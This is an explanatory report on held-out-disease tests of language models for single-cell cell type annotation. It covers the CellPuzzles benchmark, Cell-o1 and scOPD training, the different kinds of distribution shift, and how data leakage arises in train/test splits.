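# Testing whether a language model's accuracy carries over to new biological data, using diseases held out of training

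## What does it mean for a model's accuracy to carry over to new biological data?

Cell type annotation means identifying what kind of cell a measured cell is, such as a B cell or a fibroblast, from the genes it expresses. Biologists long did this by hand. Software now does much of it, and in the last few years researchers have also tried language models, the kind of system behind AI chatbots. Such a model might label most cells correctly when they come from studies like the ones it trained on. Its accuracy carries over if it does as well on cells from patients with a disease missing from its training data.

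### From a tissue sample to a label

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. A cell that is using a gene copies it into messenger RNA, so counting the RNA molecules gives a rough picture of what the cell is doing. In the common droplet method, a machine encloses each cell in its own droplet and a chemical tag marks the RNA inside, so a computer can trace every molecule back to its cell. The result is a very large, noisy table of RNA counts for each gene in each cell. *A systematic overview of single-cell transcriptomics databases, their use cases, and limitations* (Gondal, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports two common faults, which are that some droplets capture more than one cell and that the method sometimes misses a gene that the cell is using.

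An expert usually annotates clusters of cells rather than single cells, after a program has grouped the cells by similar gene expression. The expert looks for each cluster's marker genes, the genes that set it apart, by comparing the cluster with all the other cells and ranking the differences with a statistical test. The expert then checks those genes against the literature and labels the cluster. High expression of CD14 and LYZ suggests a monocyte, for example, while high expression of CD3 and IL7R suggests a T cell. Labeling takes judgement because marker genes often turn up in several clusters and experts disagree about how fine a label should be. Luecken and Theis (2019) observe in *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* that some researchers are satisfied with "T cell" where others want to separate CD4+ from CD8+ T cells.

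Almost every later analysis depends on these labels. To find out which cells a disease alters, an analyst groups the cells by label and compares patients with healthy donors within each group, so a mislabelled cell distorts both the group it joins and the group it should have joined. *Preserving malignant provenance in single-cell cancer atlases* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer in which some tumour cells come to resemble fibroblasts. If an analyst labels those cells as fibroblasts, the tumour appears to contain more supporting tissue and less cancer than it does. A molecule such as CD73 then appears to come from the supporting tissue, and drug developers may target the wrong cells. The paper presents this as a risk to test, and nobody has yet systematically measured how often it happens in large cancer atlases.

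### From a cell to a text

A language model takes text as input, so researchers have to turn each cell's row of numbers into words. They usually drop the numbers and list the gene names from highest to lowest expression. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) credits the earlier Cell2Sentence project with showing that this conversion loses very little information. But prompts commonly include only the top of the list, which can leave out a great deal of information.

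CellPuzzles, a benchmark that Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cell-o1*, adds some sentences about the donor and presents several cells together, with a shuffled list of the correct cell types. An invented input in that style, cut down to three cells with six genes each, might read:

> The donor is female. The cells originate from the lung. The patient has been diagnosed with pneumonia.
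>
> Cell 1: MALAT1, RPL41, TMSB4X, RPS27, IL7R, CD3D
>
> Cell 2: IGKC, IGHA1, JCHAIN, RPL41, MALAT1, B2M
>
> Cell 3: FTL, LYZ, TMSB4X, S100A9, MALAT1, CD14
>
> Candidate cell types: monocyte, plasma cell, T cell

Cell 1 is the T cell, cell 2 the plasma cell (its top three genes are all involved in antibody production) and cell 3 the monocyte. The evidence for cell 1 comes late in its list, because its first four genes are active in nearly every cell and are almost no help in identifying its type. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general difficulty in *MAT-Cell*, since the most abundant genes are often not the ones that separate neighbouring cell types. An expert works from marker genes, which are found by comparing clusters, whereas the language model is given the most abundant genes and can compare each cell only with the others in the prompt.

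The difficulty also arises with real data. Fang and colleagues print a ten-cell case from the ileum of a 13-year-old with Crohn disease, in which general-purpose genes dominate the top 50 for several cells. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, labeled some of those cells largely by elimination, because every remaining label on the candidate list had to be assigned to a cell.

A *batch* is a set of 8 to 15 cells from one donor, each of a different type, that the model must label together. Biologists also use the word for a group of samples that went through the same processing run, and a "batch effect" is a difference between datasets caused by laboratory, machine or protocol rather than biology. According to *Cross-Species Analysis of Single-Cell Transcriptomic Data*, such differences can enter at every step, from breaking the tissue into loose cells to the final computation. Fang and colleagues use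 both senses of "batch" in one sentence, where the cells of a batch come from the same "donor and experimental batch". This report uses "batch" only for the set of cells and calls batch effects *technical effects*.

### How a language model learns the task

A language model is first trained on a broad range of general text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on examples of one task, in this case gene lists paired with the right labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When Fang and colleagues trained their model, Cell-o1, they gave an answer a score of 1 if it labeled every cell in the batch correctly, 0 if any label was wrong, and −1 if it broke the required format.

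A reasoning model, such as Cell-o1, is trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A direct-answer model is fine-tuned to give the labels without writing out steps. Fang and colleagues made two direct-answer models for comparison.

### Three ways new data can differ

Let x be an input (the gene list and donor description) and y the correct label. A dataset has a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives how often each input occurs with each label. Distribution shift means this distribution differs between the training data and the test data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts such shifts into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

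In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule connecting inputs to labels, p(y|x), does not. For example, prolonged exposure to a tumour can switch on genes such as PDCD1 in the T cells that have entered it. Resting T cells in healthy blood express these genes weakly, but the correct label for both groups is still "T cell".

Christidis, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *scDiagnostics*, measured a similar change in blood from COVID-19 patients. They used a standard tool to copy cell labels from 24 healthy donors to 100 patients, then searched for patient cells that differed greatly from the healthy cells with the same label. They found a subset of monocytes that expressed the antiviral gene IFI6 almost five times as strongly as healthy monocytes did, compared with about 1.4 times for the patients' other monocytes (both figures are converted from the paper's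 logarithmic scale). Several annotation tools still gave many of the altered cells high confidence scores, so the scores were a poor indicator that the data had changed.

The label "monocyte" was not wrong for these cells, but it hid the strength of their antiviral response. Across 25 antiviral genes, expression rose by an average of 0.78 on the logarithmic scale in the altered monocytes, compared with 0.60 when Christidis and colleagues pooled all the patients' monocytes under their shared label. A language model can also miss an informative marker, because a handful of newly active genes can push it off the end of a short ranked list.

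*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) uses a separate term, class-conditional shift, when cells with the same label look different in early-stage and late-stage patients. Strictly speaking, the monocytes fit that term better. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (Corbetta, Finos and colleagues, 2024) groups technical and biological changes in gene expression together under covariate shift. This usage is simpler and good enough for most purposes.

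In **label shift**, the mix of cell types, p(y), changes, but each type looks the same as before, so p(x|y) does not change. This can change the best answer for a given cell. Suppose an ambiguous gene list is twice as common among naive T cells as among memory T cells. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, "naive" is the right answer two times in three. In a tissue with five memory T cells for every naive one, Bayes' rule gives a chance of 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%, that the same list belongs to a naive cell, so the best guess becomes "memory". CellPuzzles removes much of this problem because a batch holds one cell of each type regardless of their proportions in the tissue, but which types appear together can still change.

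**Concept shift** occurs when the same cell gets a different name. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024) defines it as a change in p(y|x) while the data stay the same. The obvious biological example is the choice between "T cell" and "CD4+ T cell". This arises within CellPuzzles, which has 4,428 instances of "CD4-positive, alpha-beta T cell" and another 463 of plain "T cell".

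In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how much a mismatch in labels can affect accuracy, though for whole breast tumours rather than single cells. They trained a classifier on a dataset with six tumour subtypes and tested it on two others whose labelling standard has only five. Any tumour that the classifier put in the sixth subtype therefore counted as an error. Preventing the classifier from choosing that subtype, without retraining it, raised accuracy from 73.76% to 79.74% on 987 tumours and from 63.16% to 68.42% on another 266. So some of the apparent failure to carry over came from the mismatch in labels. Liu and colleagues also tried to detect the missing subtype from the classifier's predictions alone and could not, so a tester has to look up which labels a study allows.

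Disease can bring all three shifts at once. Christidis and colleagues compared a healthy slice of mouse colon with one taken nine days into chemically induced colitis. Neutrophils had moved into the inflamed tissue and the lining had begun to break down, which changed the mix of cells. Some fibroblasts had lost the signals that support the gut's stem cells and gained inflammatory ones, which changed the inputs. The labels changed too, because colitis researchers call these cells "inflammation-associated fibroblasts", a label that an atlas of healthy tissue is unlikely to contain. Data on a new disease also tend to come from a different laboratory, which often adds technical effects. A fall in accuracy on a new disease is therefore not enough to show which of these changes caused it.

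### The accuracy gap

An in-domain test uses new examples drawn from the same collection of diseases and studies as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data in some stated way, such as the disease. The accuracy gap is the first score minus the second:

gap = accuracy in-domain − accuracy out-of-distribution

A model that labels 80% of cells correctly in-domain and 65% out-of-distribution has a gap of 15 percentage points. Attributing the whole gap to the shift assumes that the two tests are otherwise equally hard. The definition doesn't guarantee this, and the gap can be zero or negative.

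What the tester held out also matters. In *CELLXPERT*, Demir, Anderson and colleagues (2026) call disease cohorts "a natural stress test" for models of single-cell data, and test their own model on brain cells from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The model labeled cells as one of four broad types and scored 99.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But they held out one patient and one control at a time and fine-tuned the model on the remaining donors, including other Parkinson's patients. The result is therefore evidence that the model works on new people, but it doesn't show whether the model works on a new disease.

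A *held-out disease* is one from which no example entered the model's task-specific training. CellPuzzles includes a test on four of them.

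## How does the held-out disease test work, and what did it find?

In CellPuzzles, a model first trains on batches from a large collection of human studies, then labels batches in two tests. The in-domain test has 1,095 new batches from the same collection, and the held-out disease test has 539 batches from patients with four diseases absent from the training examples. Fang and colleagues released the benchmark as a preprint in June 2025, and the journal *Bioinformatics* published it in May 2026.

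### Building a batch

The cells come from CZ CELLxGENE Discover, a public database of single-cell studies whose cells are already labeled. Fang and colleagues make each batch from 8 to 15 human cells that share a donor and a processing run, and write them out in the same form as the invented three-cell example above. The model has to use every label on the candidate list exactly once.

All the cells in a batch went through the same processing run, so technical effects are unlikely to explain the differences between those cells. Technical effects can still make one batch look different from another.

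The one-to-one rule imitates how experts work, since they often look at the whole sample and give different clusters different names. It also makes each label depend on the others. A model that recognises eleven of the twelve cells gets the twelfth right by elimination. If it labels a plasma cell "B cell", it has no correct label left for the real B cell, so a valid answer can never contain exactly one mistake.

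The test counts an answer as right only if its text matches the label in the database, so it marks a correct answer wrong wherever the original researchers mislabeled a cell. The candidate list fixes in advance whether a cell should be called a "T cell" or something narrower, which is a common point of disagreement.

### The training and test sets

The model is fine-tuned on 3,912 batches, each with a solution written by o1, and trained with reinforcement learning on 6,912 batches. The two sets overlap at least partly, so their total overstates how much data the model learns from.

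The four held-out sets follow the same recipe but vary a good deal in size:

- breast cancer, 125 batches
- melanoma, a skin cancer, 63 batches
- systemic lupus erythematosus (lupus), an autoimmune disease, 100 batches
- colorectal cancer, 251 batches

Colorectal cancer therefore accounts for 47% of the held-out batches and melanoma for only 12%. Averaging the diseases equally gives a melanoma batch about four times the weight of a colorectal one.

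### How Cell-o1 learned the task

Cell-o1 began as Qwen2.5-7B, an open general-purpose model with about 7 billion adjustable parameters, which is small for a language model. Its training had two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate o1. Fang and colleagues collected 10,155 attempts by o1 at training batches and kept the written reasoning only from the 3,912 (39%) in which every label was correct. Because the filter checks only the labels, it keeps reasoning in which o1 reached the right answer by elimination or luck. It also favours batches that were easier for o1.

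Training on these traces partly teaches a small model how to lay out an answer. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival training method, tried Llama 3.1 8B on the in-domain test before and after fine-tuning it on these traces. Its share of correct labels rose from 0.5% to 62.3%. Assigning the labels at random gets one cell per batch right on average, which is far better than 0.5%, so before fine-tuning the model must mostly have failed to give a usable answer.

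The second stage was reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing score, 1 for a perfect batch and 0 for one with any mistake. The method is called group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same batch several times, and each answer's score is compared with the scores of the others:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model answers a batch eight times and two of the answers are perfect, while the other six have the right format but contain mistakes. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each perfect answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the perfect answers and less likely to produce the others.

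This scheme has two weaknesses. If all eight answers contain a mistake, they all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. An answer that swaps two cells out of twelve also scores the same as one that gets all twelve wrong.

### scOPD, a later training method

Yu and colleagues designed their method, scOPD, to give the model more to learn from. They used the same traces and 6,912 batches, but trained four different small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They score a valid answer by averaging the share of cells labeled correctly with a 1 if the whole batch is right or a 0 if it isn't. The answer with two of its twelve cells swapped now scores (10/12 + 0)/2, or about 0.42.

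They also changed how the model learns from wrong answers. The model answers each training batch eight times. If one of those answers is perfect, a slowly updated copy of the model receives it as a hint. If none is perfect, the hint is o1's trace, where one exists. The copy then goes through the wrong answers, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point, and training pulls the model's own predictions towards the copy's. This corrects the model at every token of a wrong answer, whereas Cell-o1's training gives the whole answer a single score.

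At test time, scOPD again produces eight answers and picks the one that differs least from the rest. It treats a cell as uncertain if fewer than 75% of the answers agree on its label, then has the model reconsider the uncertain cells alongside a competing answer. Yu and colleagues show this on a batch of kidney cells, where SLC12A3 indicates the distal convoluted tubule and UMOD indicates the thick ascending limb, two parts of the kidney's tubules. Cell-o1 misinterpreted such markers, and each label it assigned wrongly was then unavailable for the correct cell. scOPD labeled the whole batch correctly.

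The extra answers may be unfair to the other models, which answer only once, but most of the improvement comes from the training. With Qwen3-8B, one of the four small models, allowing only one answer lowers the average batch-level accuracy across all five test sets by just 1.0 percentage point. Going back to Cell-o1's all-or-nothing score lowers it by 8.3 points, and leaving out the second stage of training lowers it by 15.0.

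Disagreement among the eight answers is also a useful sign that the model may be wrong. Qwen3-8B got 60.5% of batches entirely right when all eight answers agreed and 5.2% when they disagreed most.

### The scores

The table shows accuracy as a percentage. All the scores come from Yu and colleagues, who tested Cell-o1 alongside their own models. The four-disease columns are this report's averages of their per-disease results, with each disease weighted equally.

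| Model | In-domain, cells | In-domain, batches | Four diseases, cells | Four diseases, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5 | 2.8 | 64.4 | 8.5 |
| o3-mini | 58.0 | 13.5 | 75.2 | 22.5 |
| o1 | 64.8 | 19.0 | 79.8 | 28.2 |
| Cell-o1 | 69.8 | 27.8 | 81.8 | 41.3 |
| scOPD, Qwen3-4B | 71.3 | 30.3 | 80.5 | 35.4 |
| scOPD, Qwen3-8B | 71.9 | 31.1 | 84.2 | 47.8 |
| scOPD, Qwen3.5-9B | 72.9 | 35.9 | 82.3 | 40.0 |
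| scOPD, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 37.4 | 81.6 | 36.4 |

Every model labeled a larger share of cells correctly on the four unseen diseases than on the familiar ones, which may mean only that the disease batches are easier. Whole-batch accuracy was also higher on the unseen diseases for every model except the Llama version of scOPD, for which it was about one point lower.

Fang and colleagues conclude that Cell-o1 achieves "state-of-the-art performance" and describe it as "generalizing well across contexts". Yu and colleagues claim "strong out-of-domain generalization across four unseen disease conditions" for scOPD. Their headline accuracy figures for Qwen3-8B, 81.71% for cells and 44.49% for batches, are averages over all five test sets, including the in-domain one. Accuracy on the four unseen diseases alone was slightly higher, at 84.16% for cells and 47.83% for batches.

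Fang and colleagues also trained two direct-answer models. The one based on Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 64.1% of cells and 29.7% of whole batches in-domain. It did much better than o1 on whole batches, without any written reasoning. Yu and colleagues report the same two figures for Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model with no training on the task. This looks like a copying error, because Llama 3.3 70B solved only one of the 539 disease batches. The table above omits these figures for Llama 3.3 70B.

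A more important discrepancy concerns Cell-o1 itself. Fang and colleagues report that it outperforms o1 by over 73%. This is a relative figure for whole batches in-domain, and since o1 scores 19.0%, it puts Cell-o1 at about 33%. Yu and colleagues report 27.8%, although their scores for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1 match the preprint's. Different generation settings might explain some of the gap. The difference affects the ranking, because at 33% Cell-o1 would beat two of the four scOPD models in-domain, and the best one's lead would shrink from almost 10 points to under 5.

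### What the averages hide

Cell-o1 leads o1 by 13 points in average batch-level accuracy across the four diseases, but that lead depends heavily on melanoma, the smallest set. Cell-o1 solved 60.3% of the melanoma batches and o1 solved 12.7%. Cell-o1 also did better on breast cancer (44.0% to 32.0%), while o1 did better on lupus (37.0% to 32.0%) and colorectal cancer (31.1% to 28.7%).

If every batch counts equally, Cell-o1's lead over o1 falls from 13 percentage points to about 6, before any allowance for chance. Converting the percentages back into whole numbers of batches gives 197 out of 539 for Cell-o1 (36.5%) and 163 for o1 (30.2%). If each disease counts equally and melanoma is left out, the averages are almost the same, at 34.9% for Cell-o1 and 33.4% for o1. Both ways of averaging are valid. Weighting diseases equally suits the question of how a model does on a typical new disease,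 though four diseases are very few to answer it with.

The melanoma set is also strange because batch and cell accuracy rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-9B, without any training on the task, solved 18 of the 63 melanoma batches, while o1 solved 8. Yet o1 labeled more of the individual cells correctly, 77.4% against 65.9%. This could happen if o1 kept confusing the same two cell types, so that it mislabeled few cells but failed nearly every batch.

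Accuracy also varied widely for Cell2Sentence, an older kind of model that labels each cell separately. It labeled 71.2% of cells correctly in breast cancer and 11.8% in lupus. Its average over the four unseen diseases, roughly 50%, doesn't describe its accuracy on either of these.

The in-domain test was also a poor guide to which scOPD model would do best on new diseases. The Llama version ranked first in-domain on both measures but third of the four on whole batches from the unseen diseases, where Qwen3-8B ranked first despite being third in-domain. Choosing the Llama version for its in-domain score would have meant batch-level accuracy 11 points lower than Qwen3-8B's on the new diseases.

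The training records show another drop in accuracy, unrelated to disease. By the fifth and last pass through the training batches, 74.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers were entirely correct. On new batches from the same collection, the finished model answered 31.1% entirely correctly. Some of this drop is expected because the model had trained on the same batches repeatedly, but a good part of what it learned did not carry over even to new batches from familiar diseases.

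### Newer general-purpose models

The general-purpose models in the table are old. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and o3-mini dates from January 2025. Nobody appears to have published scores for later frontier models on CellPuzzles or its four disease sets. The newest general-purpose models with published scores are small open ones. The strongest of these, Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 5.1% of in-domain batches without training on the task.

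The closest substitute is a test that Yang and colleagues built in the style of CellPuzzles, with fixed candidate lists and 2,400 batches each of human, mouse and monkey cells. The models tested include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. When given only each cell's 25 most highly expressed genes, all the models did badly on human cells. Cell-o1 got 24.3% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.8% and GPT-4.1 17.6%. The two general-purpose models were prompted to reason before answering.

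Yang and colleagues then gave the models differentially expressed genes, the ones that set each cell type apart. GPT-4.1 rose to 74.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.9%, while Cell-o1 reached 40.9%. Cell-o1 had trained on gene lists ranked by abundance, and it seems to have gained much less from better evidence in a different form. So its lead over general-purpose models on CellPuzzles may depend on a format that leaves out most of the genes an expert would look at.

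Later models do have scores on a broader test of single-cell data analysis, *scBench* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 52.8%, GPT-5.2 scored 45.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of eight with 29.2%. LatchBio's later *scBench Updates* reports that Gemini 3.1 doubled the earlier Gemini score, while GPT 5.5 showed no significant improvement. These percentages can't be compared with those from CellPuzzles because the tasks are different, but they suggest that o1's results are a poor guide to how well a general-purpose model could now do on the four diseases.

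## Which conditions should be held out, and how new are they to the model?

Data from a held-out disease can still closely resemble the training data. A lupus blood sample contains much the same cell types as any other blood sample, whereas a melanoma sample may come from a tissue that is absent from the training data. CellPuzzles counts both as held-out diseases. To judge such a test, a reader needs to know what else differs besides the diagnosis, and whether the model had already been exposed to the test data in some other way.

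### Levels at which data can be new

| What is new | What can stay familiar | Situation the test imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | The patient and everything else | An expert has labeled part of a sample and wants the rest done |
| Donor | The study's protocol and its naming habits | A study recruits more patients |
| Study or laboratory | Disease, tissue and cell types | Another hospital repeats the work |
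| Sequencing technology | The biology | A laboratory changes its machine |
| Tissue | Widespread types, such as immune cells | A first sample arrives from another organ |
| Disease | Tissue and most cell types | Patients have a diagnosis absent from the training data |
| Cell type | Closely related types | Researchers describe a new kind of cell |
| Species | Many genes and their functions | A laboratory moves from human to mouse tissue |

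Each cell comes from a donor and each donor belongs to a study, so a new study normally brings new donors and new cells. Tissue, disease and technology aren't nested in this way, and any one of them can be new while the others are familiar. For example, a laboratory can study a new disease in a familiar tissue with a familiar machine.

New cell types are a separate difficulty because many annotation programs choose from a fixed set of labels and can't name a type outside it. In CellPuzzles, the candidate list includes the new type's name, so a model can at least attempt a type it hasn't trained on. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that needing such a list in advance limits the use of Cell-o1 on novel cell types.

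The right level depends on the intended use. A hospital that wants to label more samples from its own study needs a test on new donors. A test on new diseases would give it little information about the model's accuracy on those samples, and might make an adequate model look poor.

### What leaks when the split is too low

Bernett, Blumenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding questions to avoid data leakage in biological machine learning applications*, describe leakage as an illicit sharing of information between training and test data. Leakage makes a model perform better in testing than it will in its intended use. In single-cell work, shuffling all the cells or batches and splitting them at random can easily cause leakage, because data from the same donor can end up in both the training and test sets.

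Suppose a lung cancer patient's sample yields three batches, with two used for training and the third for testing. Tumour cells from one patient usually resemble each other far more than they resemble another patient's, because each tumour has its own mutations and extra copies of genes. Suppose this tumour has extra copies of part of chromosome 8 and expresses several genes there at unusual levels. During training, the model learns to label cells with that pattern "malignant cell", so it labels the test cells correctly because they come from the same tumour. If another patient's tumour lacks the pattern, the model may label its cells as ordinary lung lining.

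A random split makes this almost certain. In CellPuzzles, a random split would put 1,095 of the 8,007 training and in-domain batches, or about 13.7%, in the test. If a donor supplies k batches, the chance that a given test batch has at least one companion from the same donor in training is roughly

chance = 1 − 0.137^(k − 1)

Under a random split, the chance that a held-out batch's donor also appears in the training data is 86% for a donor with two batches and 98% for a donor with three. Suppose a model recognises 95% of malignant cells in tumours it has trained on and 70% in new ones. With three batches per donor, a random split would give a score between 94% and 95%, but a user with new patients would get 70%.

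Fang and colleagues do not say whether any donors appear in both the training and test sets of their in-domain split. The paper lists thirteen data collections, which average about 616 batches each. Few single-cell studies have that many donors, so many donors probably supplied several batches. If a donor's batches fell in both sets, the in-domain scores overestimate accuracy on new patients, and any accuracy gap based on them overstates how much a new disease reduces accuracy. That would make it even harder to explain why most models scored higher on the unseen diseases.

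Splitting by disease can also leak data between training and test sets. Cancer researchers often sample healthy tissue next to the tumour, and a database may record those cells as "normal". A tester who removes everything labeled "colorectal cancer" could leave the same patients' normal colon cells in the training data. Similarly, removing only the cells labeled "lupus" would leave in the healthy volunteers from a lupus study, along with that study's technical effects and naming habits. CellPuzzles has 941 batches from its "normal" category. In *TEDDY*, Chevalier, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prevented this leak by removing every dataset that contained one of their held-out diseases, including its healthy donors.

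Overlapping disease names cause a similar problem. CellPuzzles has 1,292 batches labeled lung adenocarcinoma and 632 labeled non-small cell lung carcinoma, a broader category that includes adenocarcinoma. Holding out only the batches labeled lung adenocarcinoma would probably leave patients with that disease in training under the broader label.

Some leaks happen before training begins. Many programs keep only the genes that vary most between cells, and if a tester picks those genes using all the donors, the test donors' data affect which genes the model sees. In their Parkinson's test, Demir and colleagues filtered, scaled and selected genes separately for each split, using only the training donors. CellPuzzles ranks genes within each cell, a step that needs no information from other cells.

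### How new are the four diseases?

Fang and colleagues list 31 diseases and a "normal" category. Grouping them shows that the collection is narrow, with about 79% of the batches coming from patients with a lung disease. About 42% come from patients with cancer, nearly all of it lung cancer. Ovarian cancer has 18 batches and the leukaemias have 147. The label "malignant cell" occurs at least 1,362 times, judging by its place in the ranked list of cell types. Breast cancer, melanoma and colorectal cancer are therefore new to the model, but it has been trained on a lot of data from other cancers.

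The tissues differ more. The collection covers 48 cell types in blood, where researchers usually look for the effects of lupus, and 40 in tissue recorded simply as colon. The sigmoid, transverse, descending and ascending colon are listed separately. The list of tissues doesn't include breast or skin, but melanocytes, the cells from which melanoma develops, occur 29 times, probably in samples from the eye.

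Lupus and colorectal cancer appear to be new diseases in familiar tissues, while breast cancer and melanoma may also come from tissues that are new to the model. This is only a likely reading, because the paper does not name the tissues in the four test sets. Melanoma researchers often sample lymph nodes, and the collection has 30 cell types from lymph nodes, so the melanoma tissue may be familiar after all.

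The scores do not follow this order of novelty. Cell-o1 did best on melanoma and worst on colorectal cancer in both the original paper and the later tests by Yu and colleagues. The reverse would be more likely if new tissue were the main obstacle. Either tissue matters less than it seems to, or the four sets differ in difficulty for other reasons.

It is also uncertain whether lupus was held out of training. An appendix names it among the immune-related diseases in the collection, but the table of diseases omits it. The table's entries total 8,007 batches, exactly as many as the training and in-domain test sets combined, so the table seems to cover everything the model trained on, without lupus. The appendix probably describes all the data that Fang and colleagues gathered, including the held-out sets. Anyone with the released files could check this inference directly.

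The source of the held-out data is less clear. The appendix lists thirteen collections as all the datasets in the study, but none of their papers has breast cancer, melanoma, lupus or colorectal cancer in its title. One paper covers myeloid cells in cancer generally. The four test sets came either from collections missing from the list or from a listed collection that may also have supplied training data. If so, the model would have been tested on a new disease using data from a study already used in training.

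The list may be incomplete. Fang and colleagues' templates for turning donor records into sentences include wording for keloids, scars and localized scleroderma, three skin conditions that do not appear in the table of diseases.

### Designs that hold out something else

Chevalier and colleagues ran two tests of TEDDY, a family of models trained on gene expression from 116 million cells and no ordinary text. The tests show how much accuracy depends on the task. In the first, the model had to classify each cell's donor as healthy or as having one of thirteen diseases. The largest model was right for 72% of cells from the 82 test donors, none of whom appeared in the pretraining or fine-tuning data.

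The second test used five diseases left out of pretraining. For each one, the fine-tuned model only had to tell patients' cells from healthy donors' cells. It scored 94% on chronic kidney disease, 75% on Alzheimer's disease, 74% on Crohn's disease in children, and 56%, little better than chance, on both gastric cancer and rheumatoid arthritis. The average is 71%, almost the same as for held-out donors, but the two figures are not comparable because random guessing gets 50% in this test and about 7% in the first, which had fourteen options.

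These five diseases were absent only from the pretraining data. Chevalier and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on some donors from each disease's dataset and tested it on the others. The diseases are therefore not held out by this report's definition, and the test is closer to one on new donors. CellPuzzles instead keeps diseases out of the fine-tuning data, though they may have appeared in pretraining.

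How a tester adapts the model can also matter more than how new the data are. When Chevalier and colleagues fine-tuned the model, its accuracy was 56% on rheumatoid arthritis and averaged 71% over the five diseases. When they left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, those figures rose to 93% and 83%. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned result might have concluded that rheumatoid arthritis was too unlike the pretraining data.

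Demir and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks in their Parkinson's test. Their model, CellxPert, sorted new donors' cells into four broad types almost perfectly, but its F1 score was only 74.9 out of 100 for predicting whether the donor had Parkinson's disease. That score also varied by cell type, from 92.2 for microglia (the brain's immune cells) to 56.5 for interneurons. The donors were equally new in every case, but traces of the disease are fainter than the features that identify a cell's type and vary more from person to person. CellxPert's near-perfect score on cell types is also due in large part to the small number of labels, since it classified only 69.2% of cells correctly in a separate test with 154 types.

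In *StateXDiff*, Shi, Que and colleagues (2026) predict how a drug changes a cell's gene expression. They hold out one context at a time, either a patient, a cell type or a cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing). No cells from that context appear in the training data or in the validation data used to choose the model's settings.

They also hold out drugs, which allows a rough comparison between unseen cell lines and unseen drugs. On Tahoe-100M, a large drug-screening dataset, the gap between predicted and real cells was 1.13 for unseen cell lines and 0.61 for unseen drugs (lower is better). This suggests that a new cellular context is harder to predict than a new drug. But in the same paper's study of the model's components, the full model's results on this dataset were nearly equal, at 1.25 and 1.22.

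An experiment by Shi and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They kept the amount of training data fixed while increasing the number of cell lines from 5 to 35, and predictions for unseen cell lines improved steadily. So the variety of contexts in training affects how well a model predicts in a new one. This matters for CellPuzzles, whose 31 diseases are less varied than they sound because most are in the lung.

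### Grading the overlap

A single split measures accuracy at only one degree of overlap between the training and test data. Shi and colleagues sort their test pairs of drugs into three groups, according to whether both drugs, only one, or neither appeared separately in training. The exact pair is always new. Comparing the groups shows how accuracy changes when the model has seen fewer of the drugs.

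Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general method, SPECTRA, in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*. They make a series of splits with decreasing similarity between the training and test data, measure the model's accuracy on each, and plot accuracy against similarity. The area under the curve summarises accuracy across the whole range.

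An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose two models have the following cell-level accuracy at four equally spaced degrees of overlap, from complete to none:

| Model | Complete | Two thirds | One third | None | Average height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 76% | 70% | 55% | 71.2% |
| B | 76% | 75% | 74% | 72% | 74.3% |

Model A is more accurate on familiar data and would score higher on any test made by random splitting. Model B is the better choice for anyone whose data will differ much from the training set. Testing only the most and least familiar data would show that A's accuracy drops more than B's, but not that most of A's drop comes in the last step, to the least familiar data.

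*Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) treats making a single strict split as an optimisation problem. The DataSAIL program groups similar items, then assigns whole groups to training or test to keep similarity between the two sets as low as possible.

Both methods need a measure of similarity. Two T cells from different diseases may have more similar gene lists than a T cell and a fibroblast from the same patient, so a measure based on gene expression alone would mainly separate cells by type. To test new diseases, it makes more sense to compare cells of the same type, for example by measuring how far the T cells in a lupus study are from the nearest T cells in training. The simpler alternative is to rank the levels by how new they are to the model, with separate scores for new donors, new studies, new diseases in known tissues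 and new diseases in new tissues. CellPuzzles has two such levels, but the rank of the lower one is uncertain until someone checks the donors.

### What the model may have met before fine-tuning

The diseases are "unseen" only in the task-specific training. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for Cell-o1, and o1, whose reasoning Cell-o1 was trained to imitate, were both trained on vast amounts of general text. The papers behind the thirteen listed collections date from 2019 to 2024, and Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. Either model's training text could have included most of these papers, as well as much of the literature on lupus and breast cancer.

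Papers of this kind print marker genes and describe the cells of a tissue, but they do not print a label for each of many thousands of cells. Those labels are in large data files that a language model is much less likely to have trained on. The model has therefore probably trained on facts about the disease, but not on the answers themselves.

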